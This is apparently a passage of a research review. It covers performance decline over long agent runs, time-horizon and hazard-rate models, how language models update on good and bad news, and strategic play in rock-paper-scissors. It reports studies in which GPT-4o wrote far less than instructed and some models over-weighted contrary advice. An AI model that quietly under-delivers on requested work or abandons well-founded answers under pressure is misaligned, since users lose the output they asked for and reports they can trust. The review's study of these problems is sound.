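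Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, tried to measure this decline while it is happening. They compute three penalties between 0 and 1 at every token. One increases as attention to the prompt falls, and another as the internal state drifts. The third depends on entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it applies when entropy leaves a range that the researchers consider healthy. The weighted sum is the Fatigue Index:

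Fatigue Index = 0.40 × attention penalty + 0.35 × entropy penalty + 0.25 × drift penalty

The study covers nine openly available models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, but most of the validation used only OPT-2.7B, which generated 27,405 answers to questions from three standard datasets. The index rose with the share of repeated text in an answer, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.86. On one dataset, it ranked a random highly repetitive answer above a random answer from the rest about 98 percent of the time. (The abstract instead gives a correlation of 0.94 and a ranking figure of 95 percent.) The index was much weaker as an early warning, with correlations of around 0.4 over the first 20 tokens.

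We can conclude little about long tasks from these results, because the answers stopped at 120 tokens, roughly a paragraph, and the index rose most sharply in the first five. Repetitive text also has low entropy because it is easy to predict, so the index partly measures the repetition it is supposed to predict. Entropy alone ranked answers correctly 95 percent of the time. Attention alone did so only 31 percent of the time, which is worse than chance, although it has the largest weight in the formula. A model that is certain of a correct answer also receives the maximum entropy penalty. Marwah and colleagues limit their main claim to detecting repetition and describe "cognitive fatigue" as an analogy.

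Their other measurements are more useful for understanding the causes. With a 1,446-token input, attention to the prompt was close to zero from the first generated token, while with 192 tokens it stayed much higher. This is consistent with attention being diluted, but the effect comes from the amount of text, which can already be large at the first step. Larger models drifted about as much as smaller ones yet stayed more coherent, so drift alone is a poor sign of failure.

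In *Chatsparent*, a companion demonstration, Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues (2026) tried several remedies on a model with 7 billion parameters. Reinserting the original prompt lowered the average index from 0.36 to 0.32. That result comes from a single question, and a lower index does not necessarily mean that the answer improved.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) provides much better evidence that performance degrades within a run. Its task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. Each turn, it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total.

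If a model gets each step right with the same probability p and never corrects a mistake, it has an even chance of completing ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p) steps without error. That is 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9 percent, so a small gain per step greatly extends the task a model can finish. Sinha and colleagues used this formula as a baseline and tested whether accuracy per step stays constant.

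The researchers had models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, keep a running total without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell over the run. Earlier mistakes carried forward do not explain this fall, because the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong.

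To separate the effect of length from the effect of mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial histories that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which shows the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, so greater size had largely solved the problem of length, at least up to 100 turns. Errors in the history still made these models less accurate.

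An AI system can make more mistakes as a task goes on, even without fatigue. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a predictor assumes that the text before it comes from either a careful writer, who makes mistakes 1 percent of the time, or a careless one, who makes them 40 percent of the time. It starts with a 1 percent probability that the writer is careless, so it expects a mistake at the next step 1.4 percent of the time. After it sees one mistake, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the writer is careless to 29 percent, and the expected rate of mistakes to 12 percent. A system that continues the text in the most fitting way will then make more mistakes itself. Sinha and colleagues propose a similar explanation, in which the model produces a likely continuation of a text that happens to contain errors.

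Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason in writing before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because developers train these models with rewards for correct results, which weakens the tendency to simply continue the text. It may also be because the software removes the written reasoning of earlier turns, so the model works on each turn more independently.

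For models that do not reason in writing, keeping only the most recent turns in the context also helped. This works for a running total, where the latest figure contains everything the next step needs, but a negotiator that kept only the last few messages would lose track of earlier promises. Asking models to recheck their earlier work was less reliable, because the checks used up context and contained their own mistakes.

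Written reasoning also increased the number of additions a model could do in a single reply. The models that Sinha and colleagues tested could do no more than six at 80 percent accuracy without it, while GPT-5 managed 2,176 with it and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432.

Adding numbers is much simpler than most work given to agents, so the researchers looked for the same pattern in annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They estimate that self-conditioning resembled about 20 percent of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33 percent on a simulated shopping site, and 48 percent on household tasks described in text. These estimates are rough because it is often hard to tell which step of a real task was the first mistake. Sinha and colleagues also contrast the models with people, who usually improve with practice, but they did not test any people.

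### Long conversations and short answers

Long contexts do not always make models forget. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 12 facts and rules to remember, then added 400 to 800 words of irrelevant or contradictory text at every turn. The models had to summarise the session or answer questions that depended on the facts. GPT-4o still recalled all 12 correctly when the researchers stopped at turn 142, after at least 57,000 words of distraction. The DeepSeek model recalled all 12 correctly through turn 200.

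The test was easier than it looks because GPT-4o often repeated the facts word for word in its replies, so at each turn it could copy them from its previous answer instead of finding them at the start of a very long text. Correct answers in the context may help later ones for the same reason that mistakes hurt them. Ma and Liu also cite Du and colleagues (2025), who found that accuracy on harder problems dropped by 14 to 85 percent as the input grew longer, even though the models could retrieve all the information they needed.

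In a separate experiment, Ma and Liu found that the models often did less than they were told to do. GPT-4o wrote 326 words when asked for a 1,000-word essay, and listed five challenges when asked for at least eight. Ma and Liu call this laziness and suspect that post-training rewarded short answers. Fatigue cannot be the cause, because these were first replies in fresh contexts. When Ma and Liu added an instruction to be thorough and raised the temperature, the essay grew to 988 words. Someone who noticed such omissions only at the end of a long task could easily mistake them for a decline in performance. The experiment used only three prompts, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

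All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to current agents. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes how Cognition trusts a 2026 model, Claude Fable 5, to work through the night. This suggests that agents have become more dependable over long runs, but the piece is promotional and doesn't test whether the model's late work is as good as its early work.

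### Failure rates on longer tasks

Researchers also study long tasks by comparing how often an agent succeeds on tasks of different lengths. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and attributes the growth mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

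Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of these results. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given no failure so far. If it stays constant, success declines like a radioactive substance:

success = 2^(−t/h)

An agent's 50 percent horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 25 percent of two-hour tasks, as one would expect if a task consisted of many small steps and failure at any one of them ruined the whole. The 80 percent horizon should be ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50 percent horizon.

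Claude Opus 4.5 did not fit this prediction. On METR's original set of tasks it had a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes, so with a constant failure rate its 80 percent horizon would have been 93 minutes. METR measured only 27, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. The model therefore failed more often on short tasks than a constant rate predicts, given how well it did on long ones. If its failure rate had risen during a task, it would rarely have failed at short tasks, and its 80 percent horizon would have been longer than 93 minutes.

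Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which adds one number, k, to Ord's model:

success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant when k = 1, rises when k is above 1, and falls when k is below 1. For a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes, the 80 percent horizon is 164 minutes if k = 2 and 27 minutes if k is about 0.48. Hamilton estimated a k below 1 for every AI model he tested, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), accepted this evidence and gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis. He had expected Opus 4.5 to have a k close to the human value, which would have explained its unusual pair of horizons. But Hamilton's estimate for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other AI models, and Ord suspects that the data for any single model are too noisy to explain the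 difference.

The data do not establish Hamilton's conclusion that AI models do not accumulate errors and "in fact they get better over time". He and Ord compared success rates on different tasks and did not track when individual runs went wrong. As Ord pointed out in a footnote to his first paper, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the risk of failure at each moment stays constant within each task.

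Suppose that 35 percent of tasks at every length are hard for an agent and have a half-life of 25 minutes, while the other 65 percent are easy and have a half-life of 760 minutes. At 27 minutes, the agent succeeds on 47 percent of the hard tasks and 98 percent of the easy ones, or 80 percent overall. At 289 minutes, it fails nearly all the hard tasks but still completes 77 percent of the easy ones, or 50 percent overall. These results match Opus 4.5's 80 percent and 50 percent horizons, even though the hazard is constant within every task. If the hazard rose somewhat within each task, the combined curve could still appear to show it falling. The human k may be low for a similar reason, since METR's human results combine people of different abilities.

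METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides direct evidence that difficulty varies this much. A GPT-5 agent attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's curves therefore neither confirm nor rule out the within-run degradation that Sinha and colleagues found.

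The horizons also do not measure how long an agent can keep working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes does not mean an agent starts to fail after running for 27 minutes. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Studies of human decision fatigue usually concern a series of separate decisions like these, and if an agent gets a fresh context for each one, there is no reason to expect its decisions to get worse.

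In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. Only 5 of the 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. These figures predate a statistical correction in March. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. They do not involve bargaining with another party, so the horizons do not measure how well an agent would handle long negotiations.

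The uncertainty is even greater for anyone who needs high reliability. For a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes, a constant hazard implies that the agent succeeds 99 percent of the time on tasks of about four minutes. With k = 0.6, that falls to about 15 seconds. METR's curve has a different shape, and Ord notes that its 99 percent horizon is 20 times as long as the Weibull curve's. The METR and Weibull curves fit the existing data about equally well.

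### Comparison with human fatigue

Fatigue in people and degradation during a run in AI systems can both make late decisions worse than early ones, but they differ in ways that matter to anyone who manages or faces the decision-maker.

| | Human fatigue | Within-run degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Prolonged effort or lack of sleep changes the person's physical and mental state | A long context dilutes the instructions, and earlier mistakes in it make new ones more likely |
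| Carry-over | Follows the person into unrelated tasks | Stops with the run, unless a summary or saved note carries a mistake forward |
| Remedy | Rest or sleep | A fresh or shorter context, repeated instructions, or written reasoning before each answer |
| Predictability | Varies between people and from day to day | Repeated tests can measure it, but the results hold for one model version and its software |

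AI systems differ most from people in how they can be tested. A developer can copy an agent's context at step 100, run the next step a thousand times, then correct the earlier mistakes in the context and run the step a thousand more times. Nobody can return a tired negotiator to the same state. But the developer has to repeat the tests after each update, because a new model version or a different way of summarising can change the result.

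Restarting an agent is faster than letting a person sleep, but it can lose more information. A person who returns to a negotiation in the morning usually remembers what the other side conceded the day before. An agent restarted with a fresh context has only the information the software passes on. A full record may lead it to repeat its earlier mistakes, while a short summary may leave out the concession.

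## How language models react to good and bad news

People give somewhat more weight to good news than to bad when it concerns their own abilities or future, and about equal weight when it concerns the wider world. A language model has no health, career or savings of its own, but it may still weigh good and bad news differently, because it learned from human writing and because post-training may have rewarded an encouraging or a cautious tone. Different experiments have found that models react more to good news, to bad news, or to whatever contradicts their last answer. These results conflict less than they appear to, because most of the experiments measure something other than a difference in how models weigh good and bad news.

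### Learning from wins and losses

Early work borrowed a gambling task from psychology. For *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) had Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, play simulated slot machines that paid either 50 cents or nothing. The model saw a list of past results and picked one of two machines, 96 times in each of 50 runs. The researchers then fitted a standard learning formula to its choices:

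new value = old value + learning rate × (payout − old value)

The best fit to the language model's choices had a learning rate of 0.87 for payouts that were better than expected and 0.10 for payouts that were worse. If the model valued a machine at 25 cents, a 50-cent win would raise that value to about 47 cents, while a loss would lower it only to 22.5. A machine that wins a quarter of the time pays 12.5 cents on average, but the model's value for it would settle at around 37 cents. People in an earlier study of the same task also learned more from wins, though the difference was smaller.

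The pattern changed with the framing of the prompt. When the model also saw what the other machine would have paid, it learned more about that machine from losses than from wins. When another player made the choice, the model learned equally from both. This looks more like confirmation bias than a general preference for good news, because the model gave the most weight to results that made its own choice look right. A simpler formula with one learning rate for results that supported the choice and another for results that contradicted it fitted the data better than a formula with four separate rates. Schubert and colleagues also found the asymmetry in small networks that they had trained only to earn as much as possible in such tasks, so it may be a sensible way to play and not a flaw copied from people.

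A habit of repeating the last choice could produce much the same data. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave three newer models 100 rounds of choosing between two options, each with a one-in-four chance of a reward. At the least random settings, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after 3 percent of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9 percent. The models almost always started with the option labelled X, and in most runs they ended up choosing one option far more often than the other, though neither was better. People in a comparable task split their choices evenly.

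If a player repeats its choices regardless of the result, fitting a formula with no term for repetition can produce a very low learning rate for bad results. The equations that Schubert and colleagues fitted have no such term. Repetition would also be consistent with their finding about other players' choices, since the model then has no choice of its own to repeat. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (2024), a study of simulated learners, shows how to separate repetition from optimism by giving each learner both unequal learning rates and a running record of its past choices. Until someone fits both terms to a language model's choices, the rates of 0.87 and 0.10 are weak evidence of optimism.

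### Estimates before any news arrives

A model's general optimism or pessimism requires a different kind of test from its reaction to news. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including optimism, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.14 for optimism and 0.04 on a separate test of negativity, both small compared with its 0.60 for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number mentioned in the question.

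*OptimismBench*, by Cho and Koshiyama (2026), is a larger attempt. It describes a situation, such as a student who has attended most classes but finds some topics unfamiliar, and asks for the probability that the student passes the exam. In a separate prompt, it asks for the probability that the student does not pass. The two answers should add up to 100. The score, called Skew, is the difference between the model's answer about success and the chance of success implied by its answer about failure:

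Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72 percent chance of passing and a 20 percent chance of not passing. The second answer implies an 80 percent chance of passing, so the Skew is 72 − 80 = −8. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a negative score as pessimism and a positive one as optimism. Across 60 scenarios, 14 of 16 models had positive averages, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged −5.1 and −7.7. GPT-5.4 averaged +10.0 despite its negative score for the student. Asking in other languages changed the scores much less than switching models did.

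Skew is a poor measure of optimism because it simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100. A model that answers 70 percent for success and 30 percent for failure scores zero even if the true chance of success is 40 percent, and swapping the two answers leaves the score unchanged. A positive Skew means only that the two answers add up to more than 100, so it cannot show whether a model overrates success or failure. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gave success an average of 57 percent and failure 56 percent, rating each as more likely than not, while Sonnet 4.6 averaged below 50 percent for both (43 and 49).

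A better indicator is the average of the direct estimate of success and the one implied by the answer about failure. Calculated from the published averages for six models, it ranges from 46 percent for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 51 percent for Gemini Flash 3. Sonnet 4.6 is at 47 percent, slightly more hopeful than Gemini Pro 3.1, though it is the more pessimistic of the two by Skew. The six models differ by about 5 points on this measure, compared with 21 points on Skew. The scenarios are invented and have no true answers, so nobody can tell which models are too hopeful. Cho and Koshiyama did not put the questions to people, so the results do not show whether models are more or less consistent than humans.

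Even a perfect measure of a model's bias before it receives any news would not show how it responds to news. A model could start with an estimate 10 points too high and then weigh good and bad news equally, or start with the right estimate and discount every piece of bad news.

The inconsistency disappeared when the scenario stated a base rate, for instance that a programme accepts 25 percent of applicants. On 15 such questions, all the models repeated the stated figure and the average offset was zero. This task is much easier, since the model only has to copy a number or subtract it from 100, but the result suggests that supplying a reliable base rate, whenever one exists, is a practical remedy.

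Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 openly available models before and after post-training, so each model's size and original training text stayed the same. Skew fell in all five Qwen models, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and rose in all four Llama models, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. It rose by 53.5 points in a small Gemma model and fell by 2.8 in a Mistral model. The drop made Qwen3-14B's answers almost perfectly consistent, as its skew went from +16.1 to −0.1, but made Qwen3-1.7B's answers less consistent, as its skew went from −12.4 to −21.4.

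Post-training can therefore reverse the sign of Skew, but because of the measure's weakness, these comparisons cannot show that post-training makes a model hopeful or gloomy. Some comparisons are also unreliable because, before post-training, the two larger Llama models gave usable answers only about 60 percent of the time, and the Mistral model only 11 percent. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Llama's developers rewarded helpfulness while Qwen's rewarded truthfulness. The developer alone is not enough to predict the sign, since Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1.

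The wording of the task also affects the scores. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, six models had negative scores, as low as −69, when asked how strongly they would recommend an action and its alternative. All seven had positive scores when asked how significant the opportunities and risks were. A strongly negative score on the recommendation task means that the model recommended neither option strongly, which is a kind of caution but not a low estimate of success.

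### Reactions to better and worse evidence

Cho and Koshiyama came closer to testing news asymmetry by adding one favourable or unfavourable sentence to each scenario. For example, a startup founder had either ten years of industry experience or no previous startup experience. The favourable sentences raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 13 to 15 points, while the unfavourable ones lowered them by 7 to 10. Both models changed their estimates more in response to good news, even though their Skew scores have opposite signs.

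This does not yet show a bias, because nobody had checked whether the two sentences were equally informative. Ten years in an industry is unusual, while many founders are starting their first company. A reader may therefore have already partly assumed the bad news, in which case a Bayesian would also update less on the bad sentence.

Hospital data gave the opposite result. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence evolves* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) used intensive-care records. Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, estimated each patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours. The researchers then gave it invented new readings that were either worse or better than the last real ones by the same amount. The smallest changes were 4 breaths a minute in breathing rate, 2 percentage points in oxygen saturation and 1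 litre a minute in the flow of extra oxygen. The largest were 14 breaths, 7 points and 4 litres.

| Strength of evidence | Rise in estimated risk after worse readings | Fall after better readings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.4 points | 11.7 points | 4.8 points |
| Moderate | 30.9 points | 18.7 points | 12.1 points |
| Strong | 45.2 points | 25.6 points | 19.7 points |

The differences are large and are based on 4,545 cases, each tested in both directions. The model's estimate did not change when the prompt reported no new measurements, and barely changed when the prompt repeated the old ones.

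But equal changes in the readings are not equally informative. A patient's oxygen saturation can fall 7 points from 96 percent to 89, which is alarming, but it cannot rise 7 points. Zeng and Zhang kept the readings within physiological limits, so some of the supposedly matched improvements must have been smaller than the corresponding deteriorations. A patient whose breathing rate rises from 20 breaths a minute to 34 is getting worse, but an equal fall, to 6, is not an improvement. A good doctor might therefore also react more strongly to the worse readings.

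Measuring changes in percentage points can also make an unbiased observer look biased. Suppose a Bayesian puts a patient's risk of deterioration at 30 percent. Evidence of deterioration with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the estimate by 33 points to 63 percent, while equally strong evidence of recovery lowers it by 20 points to 10 percent. The 13-point difference is about as large as the one Zeng and Zhang found for moderate evidence.

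Zeng and Zhang tried to correct for this by dividing each rise by the distance to 100 percent and each fall by the distance to zero. By this measure, the model responded slightly more to improvement when the evidence was subtle (−0.030) and more to deterioration when it was moderate (+0.061) or strong (+0.158). But a Bayesian would not score zero on it either. The observer in the example would score −0.20, and one who started at 70 percent would score +0.20. Measuring changes in log-odds would have avoided the problem.

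The correction's flaw cannot explain all of the difference. With strong evidence, the corrected difference was 0.32 among patients with the lowest starting risk, where a Bayesian who received equally strong evidence in both directions would have scored below zero. In the other three risk groups, it was between 0.04 and 0.07. Patients at low risk probably had nearly normal readings, which left little room for improvement, so unequal evidence could account for much of the 0.32. The experiment shows that Qwen3-8B reacts more to worsening vital signs than to numerically equal improvements, but not whether it reacts too much. Other models may behave differently, since Zeng and Zhang ran this part of the study on Qwen3-8B alone.

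Noise can hide a small asymmetry. Cho and Koshiyama gave five models evidence of increasing strength and checked whether the estimates moved steadily in the right direction. In English, 28 to 33 percent of the comparisons failed this test. By contrast, Qwen3-8B's revisions with the vital signs grew with the strength of the evidence in more than 97 percent of cases, perhaps because numbers are easier to rank than descriptions.

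### Evidence for and against the model's own answer

Evidence that contradicts a belief is not always bad news, since good news contradicts a pessimist. In several experiments on how models treat evidence against their own answers, such evidence had a stronger effect than any found so far for good or bad news.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. They then gave each model advice from a fictitious second language model with an invented accuracy rate, and asked for a final answer. The model's first answer was either visible in the context or replaced by "xx". The researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the two options, so they could hide the first answer completely and still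 know how confident the model had been. This is impossible with people because they remember what they said.

Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a Google model. Across all types of advice, it changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5 percent when it was hidden. When the advice disagreed with the first answer, the figures were 39.2 and 85.0 percent. Showing the model its own answer raised its confidence by about 21 points when there was no advice, although the answer contained no new information.

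The model was not simply copying its first answer. In a follow-up, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the replacement 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for its own answers.

The same model gave contrary advice far too much weight. With its first answer hidden, it lowered its confidence by 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule required when the advice disagreed, but raised it by only 1.1 times as much when the advice agreed. Suppose the model is 75 percent confident and its adviser is right 70 percent of the time. If the adviser disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 56 percent under Bayes' rule, but a drop 2.58 times as large would leave it at about 27 percent. If the adviser agrees, its confidence should rise to 87.5 percent and would rise to about 89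 percent. Even an adviser with 50 percent accuracy, no better than a coin toss, usually persuaded the model to switch if its initial confidence was below about 77 percent.

Part of the gap between 2.58 and 1.1 arises because confidence that starts at 75 percent can fall by 75 points but rise by only 25. If the model in the example gave all advice three times its proper weight in log-odds, its confidence would change by 3.0 times the correct amount after contrary advice and 1.8 times after supporting advice. The measured gap is wider, so contrary advice probably does get extra weight. The researchers found the same overweighting in Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o. They could not test for it in o1-preview, a reasoning model, because they had no access to its probabilities.

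A model can give too much weight to its earlier estimates even when nobody offers advice. Zeng and Zhang kept a patient's current data constant and changed only the risk estimate that the prompt attributed to the model's previous assessment. Raising that figure from 10 to 90 percent increased the new estimate by 26 points. Telling the model that the earlier assessment might be wrong reduced this effect only slightly and made the new estimates less accurate on average. Showing the previous assessment increased the average error in all eight models tested.

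Models do not always give extra weight to contrary evidence. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes a courtroom game with three rounds of decisions. Models gave too little weight to weak late evidence when it contradicted stronger evidence from earlier rounds, and they still departed from Bayes' rule when instructed to follow it. These results may differ from those of Kumaran and colleagues' latitude experiment because models stick to an earlier commitment as long as it stays in the context. They may also differ because the late evidence in the courtroom game was weak, while the adviser in the latitude experiment had a stated accuracy. Neither experiment tests the other's conditions, so choosing between these explanations is still a guess.

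Models also tend to move a smaller share of the way toward a new view when it is far from their own, at least on moral questions. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7, then presented an argument for a different position. When that position was one or two steps away, the models' average answers closed 30 to 50 percent of the gap. When it was four or more steps away, they closed 7 to 24 percent. The drop was statistically significant in five of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.2, however, accepted distant positions more readily on one of the measures.

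The falling percentages exaggerate the resistance. A model that closes 40 percent of a two-step gap moves 0.8 steps, and one that closes 15 percent of a five-step gap moves 0.75, so both arguments have nearly the same effect. Better evidence of resistance is that models almost never adopted the distant position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did so in 157 trials. On factual questions, however, three of the four models tested showed no significant effect of distance. Moral dilemmas, unlike facts, have no direction that counts as good news, so this asymmetry concerns distance rather than pleasantness.

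### What a decisive test would need

The experiments have measured at least five different things, mostly in different models.

| Study | Quantity measured | Direction | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schubert and colleagues | Learning rates inferred from choices | More from wins on the chosen machine, more from losses on the other, equal when someone else chose | Claude v1.3 |
| Cho and Koshiyama, paired questions | Whether estimates of success and failure add up to 100 before any news | Above 100 in 14 models, below 100 in two | 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
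| Cho and Koshiyama, added sentence | Change in a probability estimate | More for the favourable sentence | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Zeng and Zhang | Change in estimated risk after new vital signs | More for worse readings, except that the corrected result for subtle changes is slightly reversed | Qwen3-8B |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Change in confidence compared with Bayes' rule | More for contrary advice, though a visible first answer makes switching rarer | Mainly Gemma 3 12B |
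| Wang and Koch | Share of the gap to a new moral position that the model closes | More for nearby positions | Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

None of them gives values for a and b, the separate weights on good and bad news. To estimate those weights, researchers need to know how informative each piece of news is. *BASIL* (2025), a method for studying whether models agree too readily with users, gets this information from the model itself. It collects the model's initial probability, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, and the final probability, then checks whether the four numbers are consistent. Even if they are, the model's likelihoods may still be poor. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that when a model was asked directly for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, its answers were inflated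 and often had the wrong sign.

A safer approach is to use evidence whose strength is known in advance. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gives models records of coin tosses with either 25 or 75 percent heads, which are equal and opposite by construction. A test of news asymmetry could use a coin that is equally likely to be one of two types, the first landing heads 75 percent of the time and the second 25 percent. Each head multiplies the odds of the first type by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. In one version of the prompt, the first type means that a supplier will deliver on time. In another it means that the supplier will fail, and in a neutral version it means nothing. Because the tosses are the same in every version, any difference in the size of the update must come from the meaning of the news.

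Starting from 50 percent, one good toss should raise the estimate of on-time delivery to 75 percent, and one bad toss should lower it to 25. A model that gave bad news half its proper weight would lower it only to about 37 percent. With the weights found in human studies of personal risk, roughly 0.68 for good news and 0.54 for bad, the estimate would rise by 18 points after a good toss and fall by 14 after a bad one. This 4-point difference would be harder to detect and would require many repetitions, given how often models move in the wrong direction.

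The test would also have to separate a model's different reactions to good and bad news from other habits models have shown. Some runs should start with a high estimate and others with a low one, so that good news contradicts the model's estimate as often as it confirms it. The model's previous answers should be visible in some runs and hidden in others. The news should sometimes concern the model's own principal and sometimes a stranger, because a model may favour good news only about the party it acts for. Coins are unlike real negotiations, so researchers would need to repeat the test with realistic reports whose accuracy they control.

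The difference between a and b does not measure how strongly a model reacts to evidence in general. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), 16 pieces of evidence multiplied the odds of the correct answer by about 2.7 on average for a Qwen3 model that did not reason in writing, but by only about 1.4 for Claude Opus 5. The smaller change is not necessarily a mistake, since part of what the evidence showed may not have been new to the model. Still, two models with no asymmetry could give very different probabilities after reading the same reports.

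The results would hold only for the model version and instructions tested. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on the outputs of an ideal Bayesian program made its behaviour nearly Bayesian, while training it on the correct answers did not work as well. Instructions can make a model less Bayesian. In the courtroom game, large models accurately imitated several biased updating rules when prompted to, including one that favours what a person wants to believe. A principal could therefore deliberately make an agent weigh good and bad news unequally, even if the underlying model weighs them equally.

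## Depth of reasoning, variety and learning when language models play games

In a repeated interaction, players can use the other side's past moves to predict what it will do next, and language models do this differently from people. Some models find patterns in an opponent's moves faster than people do, but in other games models keep playing the same way when people would change how they play. The size of each difference depends on the model and often on how the experimenters set up the game.

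### Finding patterns in an opponent's moves

Rock-paper-scissors is a good test of how well a player reads an opponent. Its only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. Nobody can exploit a player who does this, but that player wins only a third of the rounds on average. Doing better requires finding a pattern in the opponent's moves.

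Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used existing records of 411 people, most of whom had played a single 300-round game against one of 15 simple bots. They then had four language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the openly available GPT-OSS 120B) play each bot 20 times.

Seven of the bots followed a fixed rule 90 percent of the time, so a player who worked out the rule could win about 90 percent of the rounds. The easiest bots had rules such as playing paper after rock and scissors after paper. Two harder ones chose their next move based on whether they had just won, lost or tied. The hardest also considered how it had changed its move the time before. The other eight bots used statistics on their opponent to predict its next move and tried to beat that move.

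Against the easiest bots, people and models all won far more than a third of the rounds, and the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more than people. Against the two bots that reacted to wins, losses and ties, people and GPT-OSS 120B did little better than chance, while the other three models did clearly better. Neither people nor models found the hardest bot's pattern.

The three stronger models mainly learned faster than people, who eventually reached a similar win rate. GPT-OSS 120B won less often as the game went on. Wang and colleagues suspect that it could not use a long history, which would make this a case of within-run degradation. Against the two hardest statistical bots, people's win rate fell below one third, while the three stronger models stayed slightly above it.

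To look for the cause of these gaps, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves computer programs by trial and selection. The search started from a program that gave rock, paper and scissors equal probability. The system gave a language model earlier programs with their scores, and the model proposed a change. Other software then fitted the new program's numerical settings to some of the recorded games, and scored the program on how well it predicted other games and how simple its code was. Programs that scored well became the starting points for further changes.

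For each player, the researchers chose the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one. The program for Gemini 2.5 Flash typically gave the model's actual move a probability of about 49 percent, compared with 33 percent for a random guess.

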